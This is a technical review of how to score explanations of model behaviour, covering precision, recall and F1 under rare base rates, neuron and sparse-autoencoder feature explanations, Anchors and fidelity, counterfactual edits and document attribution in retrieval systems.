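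One reason people prefer longer rules may be that they misread "and". In a rule it narrows the group, but in everyday English "friends and colleagues" includes more people than "friends". When Fürnkranz and colleagues screened out workers who misunderstood the word, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened to 0.28 for mushrooms. Workers also tended to prefer rules with at least one condition that seemed highly relevant, and a longer rule is more likely to include one.

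Another experiment used the film rules and showed workers each rule's precision and the number of films it was based on. Workers' preferences correlated with precision (0.24) but not significantly with the number of films. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the second for 29 of 55 (53%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers who judge rules this way would prefer the auditor's tiny rule to the middle one.

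These workers weren't experts, but Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a program's rules as too short. In a 2011 study, people working with larger models answered questions more slowly and less accurately. Extra conditions may therefore make a rule more convincing but harder to use.

### From a group of errors to a correct hypothesis

People who look for a model's weaknesses often start from examples and have to write the rule themselves. Slice-discovery algorithms help by grouping similar inputs on which the model makes many errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from these groups.

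The model detected objects in photographs, such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of up to 20 photographs and, for each group, described where they thought the model did badly, which gave 180 hypotheses. Some groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. Johnson and colleagues then found other photographs that matched each description, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the hypotheses.

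| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs matching the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Students found the groups from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, but descriptions that fitted their groups well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two algorithms.

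This is probably because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model detects stop signs in snow as reliably as it does elsewhere. An algorithm can still collect the snowy photographs on which the model failed, and people who see them will conclude that snow is the problem. But they can't judge the precision of the rule "fails in snow" from this group, because it leaves out most of the snowy photographs on which the model succeeded.

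Different people also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. The three students who saw each group gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two algorithms. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. An auditor therefore can't judge from the score of a group of examples how good the resulting explanation will be. Someone has to write the explanation down and test it on other examples that fit it.

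### From a true explanation to a better decision

An explanation can be true and convincing without improving any decision. Whether it helps depends on what its user can do. An auditor with time to read 200 transcripts will find about four harmful ones by choosing at random from all the transcripts, about 24 by choosing at random from the 1,500 that the broad rule covers, and 120 by reading the 200 that the middle rule covers. With time for 1,500 transcripts, the auditor will do better with the broad rule, finding 180 harmful ones, compared with about 131 from reading the middle rule's 200 and another 1,300 chosen at random from the rest.

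Experiments on teaching people about a model's failures show why researchers should measure beliefs and decisions separately. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues taught people when GPT-3.5-turbo tends to fail on multiple-choice questions, but this didn't make their answers more accurate when they worked with the model. Stringham and colleagues thought people might have learned when to distrust the model but been unable to answer the questions themselves. They repeated the experiment with the same automatically generated descriptions and asked 20 people only whether they would use the model for each question.

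After the teaching, 18 of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures better, and the average improvement was statistically significant. But everyone received the teaching and saw the same questions before and after it, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, who may be unlike most users.

The results also varied greatly by subject:

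| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before teaching | Correct predictions after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Nearly all the subjects on which people improved were named in the descriptions they had learned. Where they got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit the question. The usual measures assume that everyone agrees on which examples meet a rule's condition. When people have to decide this for themselves, a rule's precision in the data may differ from its precision in use.

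## Which measures work for explanations of neurons and internal features?

For neurons in language models, another language model usually judges which texts fit an explanation, and a measure compares these judgements with the neuron's activations. F1 requires each activation to be converted to yes or no, while correlation can also use the activation's strength.

Many recent explanations describe features instead of neurons, because single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns to represent a layer's activity as a sum of features from a very large set, with only a few active at once. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders with up to 131,000 features per layer, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time. They estimate that a given feature is active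 in less than 0.01% of contexts. The auditor's base rate of 2% is more than 200 times as high.

A useful measure has to penalise both explanations that are too narrow and explanations that are too broad. When Paulo and colleagues showed a language model only the texts that activated a feature most, it often wrote a specific explanation that missed the feature's weaker activations. When they showed it texts from every level of activation, some explanations became too broad to mean much.

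### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 measures into one framework and tested whether each could detect both errors. Their two tests generalise the earlier pet neuron example, where precision didn't penalise "cat" and recall didn't penalise "animal".

The missing-labels test takes a correct explanation and the list of inputs that meet it, then removes half of those inputs at random, so the explanation becomes too narrow. The extra-labels test instead doubles the original list by adding random inputs, which makes the explanation too broad. Both changes should lower the score. A measure passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons.

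A rule that covers exactly the auditor's 200 harmful transcripts can be narrowed or broadened in the same way. The narrow version covers only 100 of them, and the broad version covers all 200 plus 200 harmless ones.

| Measure | Exact rule | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Harmful rate inside the rule minus rate outside | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
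| WRAcc, as a share of its maximum | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Only the last three measures fall substantially in both cases.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from vision and language models in eight settings, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. These were the results:

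| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1, IoU |
| Failed the missing-labels test, so favours narrow explanations | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Failed the extra-labels test, so favours broad explanations | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on "top-and-random" samples |
| Failed both tests | Accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation |
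| Unclear | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

Cosine similarity is correlation computed without first subtracting each list's average. AUC is the chance that a random active input fits the explanation better than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the cutoff for meeting the condition changes. The "inverse" measures swap the roles of the explanation and the neuron. The eighteenth measure, rank correlation on top-and-random samples, also fell short of 90% on both tests.

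Some of these are familiar measures under other names. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive ones, which equals (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2. It therefore ranks explanations of a given neuron in the same order as WRAcc. Inverse balanced accuracy is (1 + d) / 2, where d is the neuron's rate of activity inside the rule minus its rate outside. The JANUS audits used this difference, with errors in place of activity, to select properties. The test results therefore indicate that WRAcc is lenient towards broad explanations and the difference in rates towards narrow ones.

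### Why rare activity matters

Most of the failures occur only when the neuron is rarely active. In the extra-labels test, the number of false positives equals the number of active inputs. Balanced accuracy divides these false positives by the number of inactive inputs, so its penalty shrinks as activity becomes rarer. The simulated neurons show the effect:

| Share of inputs that activate the neuron | Fall in balanced accuracy | Fall in F1 | Fall in correlation, rescaled to 0–1 |
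|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

A measure that works well for a neuron active on a tenth of inputs can therefore be almost useless for an autoencoder feature.

This agrees with what data miners found about irrelevant examples. F1 and IoU are null-invariant, and correlation approaches a null-invariant measure as the target becomes rare. Precision and recall are also null-invariant, but each fails one of the tests. A measure for rare features has to count both false positives and missed activity, and compare them with the number of active or covered inputs rather than the whole collection.

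Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient. The simulated neurons were active on at most half of the inputs, so the tests don't reveal the known weakness of F1 with common targets. They also don't check whether a score could be due to luck in a small sample, or determine how a measure should weigh narrow errors against broad ones.

Random changes to the labels might seem artificial, so the paper also reports a test that replaces each category with a real one that contains it or falls within it, taken from a hierarchy of image labels. The same measures passed and failed, but some of the figures were quite different. With random extra labels, balanced accuracy fell noticeably for none of the neurons in one image classifier. With real larger categories, it fell noticeably for 65% of them, probably because some of those categories were much more than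 twice as large as the originals. Real mistakes can be easier to detect than the random ones in the test.

### Neurons whose function is known

A second experiment used units whose correct explanation is known, mainly neurons in the last layer of a classifier, which each correspond to a class the model learned to recognise. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. They summarised the ranking with AUPRC, which is 1 if all the correct pairs come first and close to 0 for random guessing.

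| Measure | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.8765 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.8666 |
| AUPRC | 0.8406 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.8140 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 0.8087 |
| Precision | 0.8039 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.7979 |
| Accuracy | 0.7215 |
| Recall | 0.6722 |
| Correlation on top-and-random samples | 0.6606 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.0853 |

The five measures that passed both tests ranked highest, but precision was only about 0.01 behind F1. So failing a test doesn't always make a measure much worse at picking the right explanation from a given list.

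Correlation's lead over F1 is larger, likely because, as the paper suggests, F1 discards the strength of each activation and no single cutoff suits every neuron. The result is therefore good evidence for using activation strength when it is available, but it doesn't show that correlation beats F1 when both lists contain only yes and no, as they do for the auditor. The paper also warns that last-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones, for which nobody knows the correct explanation.

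Cosine similarity came second but has a serious flaw. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of one set of units, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other measures' results stayed the same. Adding a constant needn't change what a hidden neuron does, because the next layer can cancel it out. The researchers recommend correlation instead, since it subtracts the averages, which removes the effect of any added constant.

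### What balanced sampling does to a score

All these results assume a sample with the same mix of active and inactive inputs as the full data. Labelling such a sample is expensive, because almost all of it is inactive, so many evaluators take equal numbers of both. The effect on precision follows from its formula. If π is the base rate, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

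Sampling the two groups separately leaves *R* and *F* unchanged, apart from chance variation, but sets π to one half. The formula then becomes *R*/(*R* + *F*). For the auditor's broad rule, this gives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.135), or the 87% from the first section, instead of the true 12%.

The measures that passed both tests change as well:

| | Middle rule, all transcripts | Broad rule, all transcripts | Middle rule, balanced sample | Broad rule, balanced sample |
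|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 12% | 99% | 87% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Correlation | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

F1, IoU and correlation all rank the middle rule above the broad one on the full data, but below it on the balanced sample. Even a good measure can therefore misrank rules if the sample's mix of examples differs from that of the full data.

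The distortion is much greater for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 0.01% of texts, and its explanation covers all of those texts and 1% of the others. The balanced sample gives a precision of 99%, but the true precision is about 1%.

An evaluator who knows the sampling rates can correct for them. The auditor's balanced sample contains 200 of the 9,800 harmless transcripts, so each one represents 49. The broad rule covers about 27 of the 200, which gives an estimate of about 1,320 false positives and brings the estimated precision back to 12%.

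The correction doesn't restore the information lost by taking a small sample. On average, the middle rule covers only 1.6 of the 200 sampled harmless transcripts. There is about a 19% chance that the sample contains none of the rule's false positives, in which case the corrected precision is 100%. With one false positive it is 71%, and with three it is 45%. A precise estimate for a rare feature needs many inactive examples, or a way to find those the explanation covers.

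### Top examples and random ones

A related sampling method became standard after *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), GPT-4 received the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most, and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

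Neurons are active so rarely that a small random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores from top-and-random sampling, which mixes strongly activating texts with random ones. In its summary of the same title, OpenAI reports that explanations for over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, though the vast majority scored poorly.

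Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show why a high score of this kind can mislead. The scores used five top-activating texts and five random ones. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the five top texts all contain "2000" and the explanation predicts them correctly. The error shows up only if a random text contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance that any of the five contains it is about 0.5%, so the faulty explanation will nearly always get a perfect score.

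They then tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. To estimate precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences. To estimate recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered it. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. One neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

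These figures aren't directly comparable with the original scores, because the test counted any activation above zero, while the original scores gave most weight to strong activity. The test also counted each listed phrase equally, however common it was in ordinary text. But the results are poor for explanations from the top 0.6% of neurons, and within this group, explanations with higher original scores didn't tend to have higher F1 scores.

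Oikarinen and colleagues tested the sampling method with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% by activation and 25 random ones. Doubling the labels lowered correlation for 99.9% of real neurons on the full data, but for only 60% on top-and-random samples. For simulated neurons active on 0.1% of inputs, the figure was 2.7%. Half of such a sample is strongly activating inputs, so correlation measures little besides recall on the strongest activity.

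Later scoring methods have some of the same problems. Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should distinguish texts that activate a feature from texts that don't, so they ask a language model to sort a mixture of both using the explanation. Their research group, EleutherAI, notes on its blog that these scores still favour recall over precision, because random inactive texts are a weak test of precision, and that the problem gets worse as features become sparser.

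Other methods ask a language model to write new texts that fit the explanation, then check whether those texts activate the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that these methods favour slightly narrow explanations, while the sorting tests favour slightly broad ones, and uses both. If a feature responds to pets, every text written for "dog" will activate it, but a sorting test will include some cat texts that "dog" misses.

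Broad explanations can also pass a very lenient version of the writing test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and accepts the explanation if average activation is higher on the first five. For the pet feature, "animals" could pass with one text about a dog and four about wild animals, if the neutral texts don't activate the feature.

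*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses harder counterexamples. A language model writes texts that fit the explanation and others that are close in meaning but don't fit it. An explanation passes only if at least 80% of the fitting texts activate the feature and at least 80% of the others don't. "Dog" would fail because texts about cats activate the feature, and "animals" would fail because texts about bears don't. This test finds errors that random texts would miss, but it doesn't estimate precision on ordinary text, where near misses may be common or rare.

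### A hundred rules for one feature

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) replace English explanations with explicit token patterns. They studied GPT-2 small's attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output, then used the network's weights to work out which pairs of tokens should activate each feature.

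The simplest kind of rule is a skip-gram rule, which requires one token and then another at any later point. For example, one feature in the first layer is active mostly when "then" follows an earlier "If". For more varied features, many such rules can be joined with "or", so that the feature is predicted to be active if any of them applies. Around 100 skip-gram rules reportedly describe a majority of features well, with worse results in later layers.

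They tested each feature on the 100 prefixes (beginnings of texts) with the highest activations and 100 random prefixes with none, using half of these for training and half for evaluation. The sample is balanced, and its active half includes only the strongest activations. Suppose a set of rules covers 80% of the active prefixes and 2% of the inactive ones (one of 50). Its precision would be 98% in the test, but only about 4% on ordinary text if the feature is active at one position in 1,000. False positives are a particular concern here because a list of 100 patterns has many chances to match by accident.

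The paper also gives a set of rules a precision of 1 if it never applies to a test prefix, which can inflate the average. If the rules for 40 of 100 features never applied and the rest had a precision of 70%, the average would be 82%. The paper reports F1 too, which avoids this problem because such rules have a recall of zero. F1 is the better measure when a feature has only a few rules.

A hundred rules are also a long explanation. Specifying which 100 of a feature's 10,000 candidate pairs to use takes about 800 bits, while the yes/no labels of its 100 training prefixes take only 100 bits. The rules come from the network's own weights and are tested on separate prefixes, so their length doesn't mean that they fit by luck. But a list this long is more like a partial copy of the attention head than a summary for a reader.

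The most useful finding may be the exceptions, which are tokens that suppress a feature that would otherwise be active. In the paper's illustration, "speaks" after a Canadian city makes "English" more likely, but "Montreal" counteracts this effect. Friedman and colleagues found possible suppressing tokens for many features, though the paper's figures range from over a quarter of features to a majority. People who study only the texts that activate a feature tend to miss these exceptions, because the feature is weak or inactive where they apply.

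### Active but not necessarily used

Even an explanation that predicts a neuron's activity perfectly may not show what the neuron does for the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The activations would be the same in both cases, so any score based on activations can't distinguish them.

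To tell them apart, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron's activation replaced by its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should answer 2001.

One set of tests of this kind used groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanation scores changed the output about as often as choosing them at random. Explanation scores worked somewhat better for explanations about numbers. Choosing neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant tokens in the test inputs worked much better than either method. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect.

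So matching activity is some guide to what a neuron does, if the match is good. But the successful groups contained hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. Swapping a single neuron is a strict test, because a neuron that contributes a small part of the information about the year may not change the answer by itself.

Some features are easier to describe by their effects on the output than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls it most rigorous to test whether a feature affects the output as its description predicts.

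*From Input to Output* compares what activates a feature with what it promotes. The researchers amplified features in the small model Gemma 2 2B and recorded which next tokens became more likely. For 215 of 250 features, the descriptions of both inputs and effects passed the paper's tests. A language model then compared the two descriptions, and the researchers reviewed its judgements.

| Relation between inputs and effects | Share of the 215 features | Example |
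|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Active on construction materials; promotes "mortar" and "limestone" |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | Active on tourism; promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai" |
| No established relation | 7.0% | Active on "progress"; promotes British forms such as "whilst" |

The share of features whose inputs and effects differ, 70.7%, depends on how strictly one defines "the same concept", since tourism and tourist destinations are closely related. But even a small difference can matter to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour, because a description of the inputs doesn't tell them which words the model will produce when the feature is amplified.

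Tests based on a feature's effects can also be lenient. *SAEExplainer* amplifies the feature and two random ones, then asks a language model which set of outputs fits the description. A random guess would be right a third of the time, and a vague description may be enough to rule out two unrelated features. *From Input to Output* instead rewards a description for the promoted tokens it covers and penalizes it for the suppressed tokens it wrongly includes, so an overly broad description can lose points.

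### Rules for when a neuron matters

The most direct way to combine rules with interventions is to have the rule predict the intervention's effect. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) do this in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* for arithmetic problems with numbers from 0 to 299. They replace one neuron's activation with its average value and record whether the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A rule then predicts these changes from properties of the problem, such as whether the result lies between 175 and 200.

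Testing every neuron separately would be slow, so the program disables groups of neurons, drops the groups with little effect and splits the others in half until single neurons remain. Where the researchers could also test every candidate neuron, the search needed about 2% as many interventions. It found 129 of the 133 neurons with the strongest effects, but only 791 of all 1,198 neurons whose removal changed at least 20% of the results in some group of test examples. It can miss a neuron whose effect is hard to detect within a larger group.

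Each rule's score was the correlation between predicted and actual changes, and a rule counted as good if it scored at least 0.70. When changes are rare, a rule with 70% precision and 70% recall would score about 0.70.

| Model | Arithmetic accuracy | Influential neurons found | Good rules on held-out data | Good rules when fitted and scored on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 |
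| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 |

Across this task and a second one, getting models to comply with harmful requests, the program found 1,749 influential neurons. For 399 of them, it found rules that performed well on held-out data. Correlation on held-out data is a sensible way to score such rules.

For Qwen2-7B, however, far fewer rules reached 0.70 when they were fitted and scored on the same data than when they were scored on held-out data. This is odd, because scores are normally higher on the data used for fitting. The held-out problems may have been easier to predict, or the scores may vary enough that many rules pass by a small margin. The results for GPT-J also cover little of the task. Disabling the neurons one at a time could make every correct answer wrong, but the model had answered only 2% of the problems correctly.

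Before looking for neurons, the paper's program learns rules that separate the model's successes from its failures, and uses them to choose test examples. As a control, the researchers made these initial rules deliberately wrong by shuffling the success labels, and the number of good final rules fell from 399 to 124. When the program skipped the initial rules and grouped examples by the model's internal representations instead, it found 342 good final rules. Sensible initial rules therefore help, but only modestly compared with this grouping.

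Some of the 124 rules from the control may be correct, because even there the program learned its final rules from real changes in the model's answers. The 124 is therefore not an estimate of how many of the 399 rules are due to luck. To estimate that, the researchers would need a different control in which they shuffle the changes in the model's answers.

Sovrano and colleagues say their evidence shows that a neuron is necessary in a particular test, not that it is sufficient or that the rule is the only good description. Replacing an activation with its average can put the network in an unusual state and cause side effects. They also intervened only while the model was writing its answer, so they could have missed neurons that matter while it reads the problem. A rule that predicts when disabling a neuron spoils an answer also doesn't show what the neuron calculates. For example, a neuron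 that matters for results between 175 and 200 might help with the addition or only with writing the first digit.

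## Which measures work for rules that describe a model's outputs?

A rule about a model's outputs names a property of the input and predicts what the model will do. Anyone who can run the model can check such a rule without looking at its neurons. They can also write new inputs to test the rule, so they have to choose which inputs to count, a choice that doesn't arise with a fixed collection of transcripts.

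### Agreement with the model

*Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed four criteria for judging rules extracted from a neural network. Accuracy is how often the rules give the right answer on new examples. Fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network. Consistency is whether rules extracted after separate training runs classify new examples the same way. Comprehensibility depends on how many rules there are and how many conditions each one has.

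Accuracy and fidelity can conflict. Suppose a network that approves or refuses loans is right 80% of the time, and a set of rules agrees with it on 95% of applicants. The rules' accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, reaching 85% if they disagree with the network only where it is wrong. Those rules would make better loan decisions than the network, but they would fail to reproduce a quarter of its mistakes, which an auditor wants to find.

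Some papers report accuracy where fidelity would be more informative. In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel (2021) extracted rules from a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that predicts hourly demand for rental bikes. Together the rules covered 78% of the test examples and had an average error of 29 bikes, compared with 25 for the forest. But two models with similar average errors can make different predictions for the same hour, so these figures don't measure how closely the rules follow the forest.

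Rules can also have high fidelity and still miss a rare behaviour. With yes/no outputs, fidelity is calculated like accuracy, with the model's behaviour as the target, so it is misleading in the same way as accuracy when the target is rare. Rules that never predict harm score 98%, while the broad rule scores 86.6%. Reporting fidelity separately for each kind of output solves this problem. The rules that never predict harm score 0% on harmful transcripts and 100% on harmless ones, while the broad rule scores 90% and 87%.

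Sovrano and colleagues note that as a network's behaviour becomes more complex, the rules describing it become less faithful unless they also become more complex or cover only part of the input space.

### Rules for one output at a time

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains single outputs. In one example, a model rates the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. The explanation, called an anchor, is that the model almost always rates a sentence containing "not" and "bad" as positive.

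The target of such a rule is "the model gives the same output as on the original input". To measure precision, the program makes copies of the sentence, keeping the words in the rule and randomly replacing others with similar words. Precision is the share of these copies on which the output stays the same. A rule passes if its precision is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Among the rules that pass, the program selects the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of copies that meet the rule's condition when any word can be replaced.

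The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It takes more samples where the candidates are hard to tell apart. Adding a condition cannot raise coverage, so the search discards any candidate whose coverage is below that of the best anchor found so far.

Being able to make new inputs is a large advantage. The auditor's narrow rule was right ten times out of ten, but its lower confidence bound was 74%. Showing a precision of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 correct predictions without an error. The auditor has no more transcripts that meet the narrow rule's condition, but Anchors can generate more copies and run the model on them.

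The precision threshold determines how general the chosen rule will be. None of the auditor's four rules would pass at 95%. At 50%, the narrow and middle rules would pass, and the middle rule would be chosen for its higher coverage. At 10%, all four would pass, and the broad rule would be chosen.

A fixed threshold also works badly when an output is very common or very rare. The auditor's model is harmless 98% of the time, so if that were also true on altered inputs, a rule with no conditions would already be an anchor for "harmless". This seems to happen in practice. On a dataset about employees leaving their jobs, Amoukou and Brunel found that anchors had 0.82 conditions on average, so some must have had none.

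At the other extreme, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that outputs from rare classes or near a decision boundary may need very specific anchors. In one example, the model gave its income prediction a probability of only 57%, and the anchor used nine of the person's 12 listed attributes. Reporting how often the output stays the same with no rule would help readers interpret an anchor's precision, just as the base rate does for other rules.

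Anchors helped people predict what a model would do. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict outputs on four tasks and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Across the tasks, 93% to 100% of the students' predictions were correct after they saw one anchor, compared with 58% to 98% after they saw one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that gives each input feature a weight. Students with anchors also made fewer predictions (on 43% of the income cases, for example, compared with 89% with LIME), so part of the benefit was that they knew when the explanation didn't apply.

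A single anchor usually covers few cases. On data about people released from prison, the average anchor for one model covered 4.8% of test cases, but ten anchors chosen to cover different cases together covered about 50%. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers still use Anchors widely as a baseline.

### The inputs behind the score

An anchor's precision depends on how the program alters the inputs, even when the rule and the model stay the same. Suppose a model gives curt replies to requests that contain both the word "urgent" and a deadline, and a user wants to explain one such reply. If the alterations leave the deadline in place 96% of the time, the rule "contains 'urgent'" has a precision of 96% and passes. If they remove the deadline half the time, its precision is 50%. If 30% of real requests with "urgent" have a deadline, its precision in real use is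 30%.

For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept part of a photograph and laid another photograph over the rest. A network still recognised a beagle with a human body, so the test showed which parts of the dog its prediction depended on. But they call these images "quite unrealistic" and say the method can't be used to compare explanations of different images. *GANchors* (2019) replaced the overlays with images from a generative model to get closer to the network's training data.

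Knowing the name of the method isn't enough to tell which inputs an evaluator used. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the official program for text alters sentences differently from the original paper. By default it also picks the shortest passing rule instead of the one with the highest coverage. Shorter rules usually cover more, but a rule with one rare word can cover less than a rule with two common ones.

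In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues checked anchors by translating small networks into logical formulas. A program could then estimate very closely how many of the possible inputs that met an anchor's condition got the predicted output. They found the anchors fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others.

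One of their two tests gave every combination of feature values equal weight, which would include impossible combinations, such as a husband who has never married. A low score on that test doesn't mean Anchors measured precision wrongly on its own altered inputs. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) applied a stricter standard, under which a single counterexample anywhere makes an explanation incorrect. Most explanations failed, as expected for rules meant to have only 95% precision around one input.

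High average precision can also hide a group of exceptions. A rule that covers people aged 20 to 60 could have a precision of 95% even if the model gives a different output for everyone over 58. Amoukou and Brunel's rules exclude this case because they must meet the required precision for every combination of values of the features they name, not just on average.

### Do the same inputs give the same rules?

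Amoukou and Brunel also tested whether anchors stay the same when the input hardly changes. For each of 100 test cases in three datasets, they made 50 copies by adding random noise too small to change the model's prediction. They counted the different rules that each method produced for the 50 copies.

| Dataset | Different rules per case, Anchors | Different rules per case, Amoukou and Brunel's method |
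|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 10 | 1.5 |
| Nhanesi (health) | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Attrition (employees leaving) | 14 | 1.1 |

On Compas, Anchors gave an average of seven different rules even with no noise, so the method's own random sampling caused much of the variation. The test comes from the developers of a competing method, and the different rules may cover almost the same cases. Still, someone who runs Anchors once could easily have received a different rule.

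The fixed threshold explains some of this variation. A rule with a true precision of 95% will fall above the threshold in some samples and below it in others. *A Sea of Words* (2022) proves that similar precision estimates lead to similar anchors for text, but notes that if the threshold stays fixed, a shorter rule can cross it and replace the original. An auditor can check for this by repeating the search and comparing which inputs the resulting rules cover.

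### Changing only the condition

Anchors keeps the condition and changes the rest of the input. An auditor has to change the condition and keep everything else the same to find out whether the condition itself affects the output.

This would have exposed the earlier rule about transcripts that mention a file, which did well only because most of the harm happened in agent tasks. An auditor could take 100 agent tasks that mention a file, write a copy of each without the mention, and run the model on both versions. Suppose only the original leads to harm in 12 pairs, only the edited copy does in one, and both versions give the same result in the other 87.

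If the mention had no effect, each of the 13 changed pairs would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur about 0.3% of the time, so the mention is probably a trigger. A split of 7 to 6 would suggest it is mainly a correlate. The comparison also works when a model gives different answers to the same prompt, since random changes should go in both directions about equally often.

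Edits can produce misleading results, because deleting the mention of a file also shortens the prompt and may make the task impossible. To control for the shorter length, the auditor can make a third version that removes an unrelated phrase of similar length instead. The auditor should also read the edited prompts to check that they still make sense.

Such a test can't replace precision. In this example, mentioning a file raises the rate of harm by 11 percentage points, but most tasks that mention one are still harmless. A real trigger can fail the Anchors test because it works only in combination with something else, as "urgent" does, and an irrelevant condition can pass if the output hardly ever changes.

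### Trying every combination of sources

Some systems let us test a whole set of related edits. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up documents and adds them to a language model's prompt. *RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds which of these documents are enough to produce a given kind of answer. The user supplies a yes/no test for the answer, which can be a simple text match or another language model's judgement.

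Suppose the system retrieves five documents about a library, and the user wants to know why the model says the library opens at 9 a.m. The prompt could include any of 32 possible sets of these documents. The rule "documents 2 and 5" is valid only if the model gives this answer for all eight sets that contain both. RUBEN reports only minimal rules, so if document 2 alone were enough, it would report "document 2" instead.

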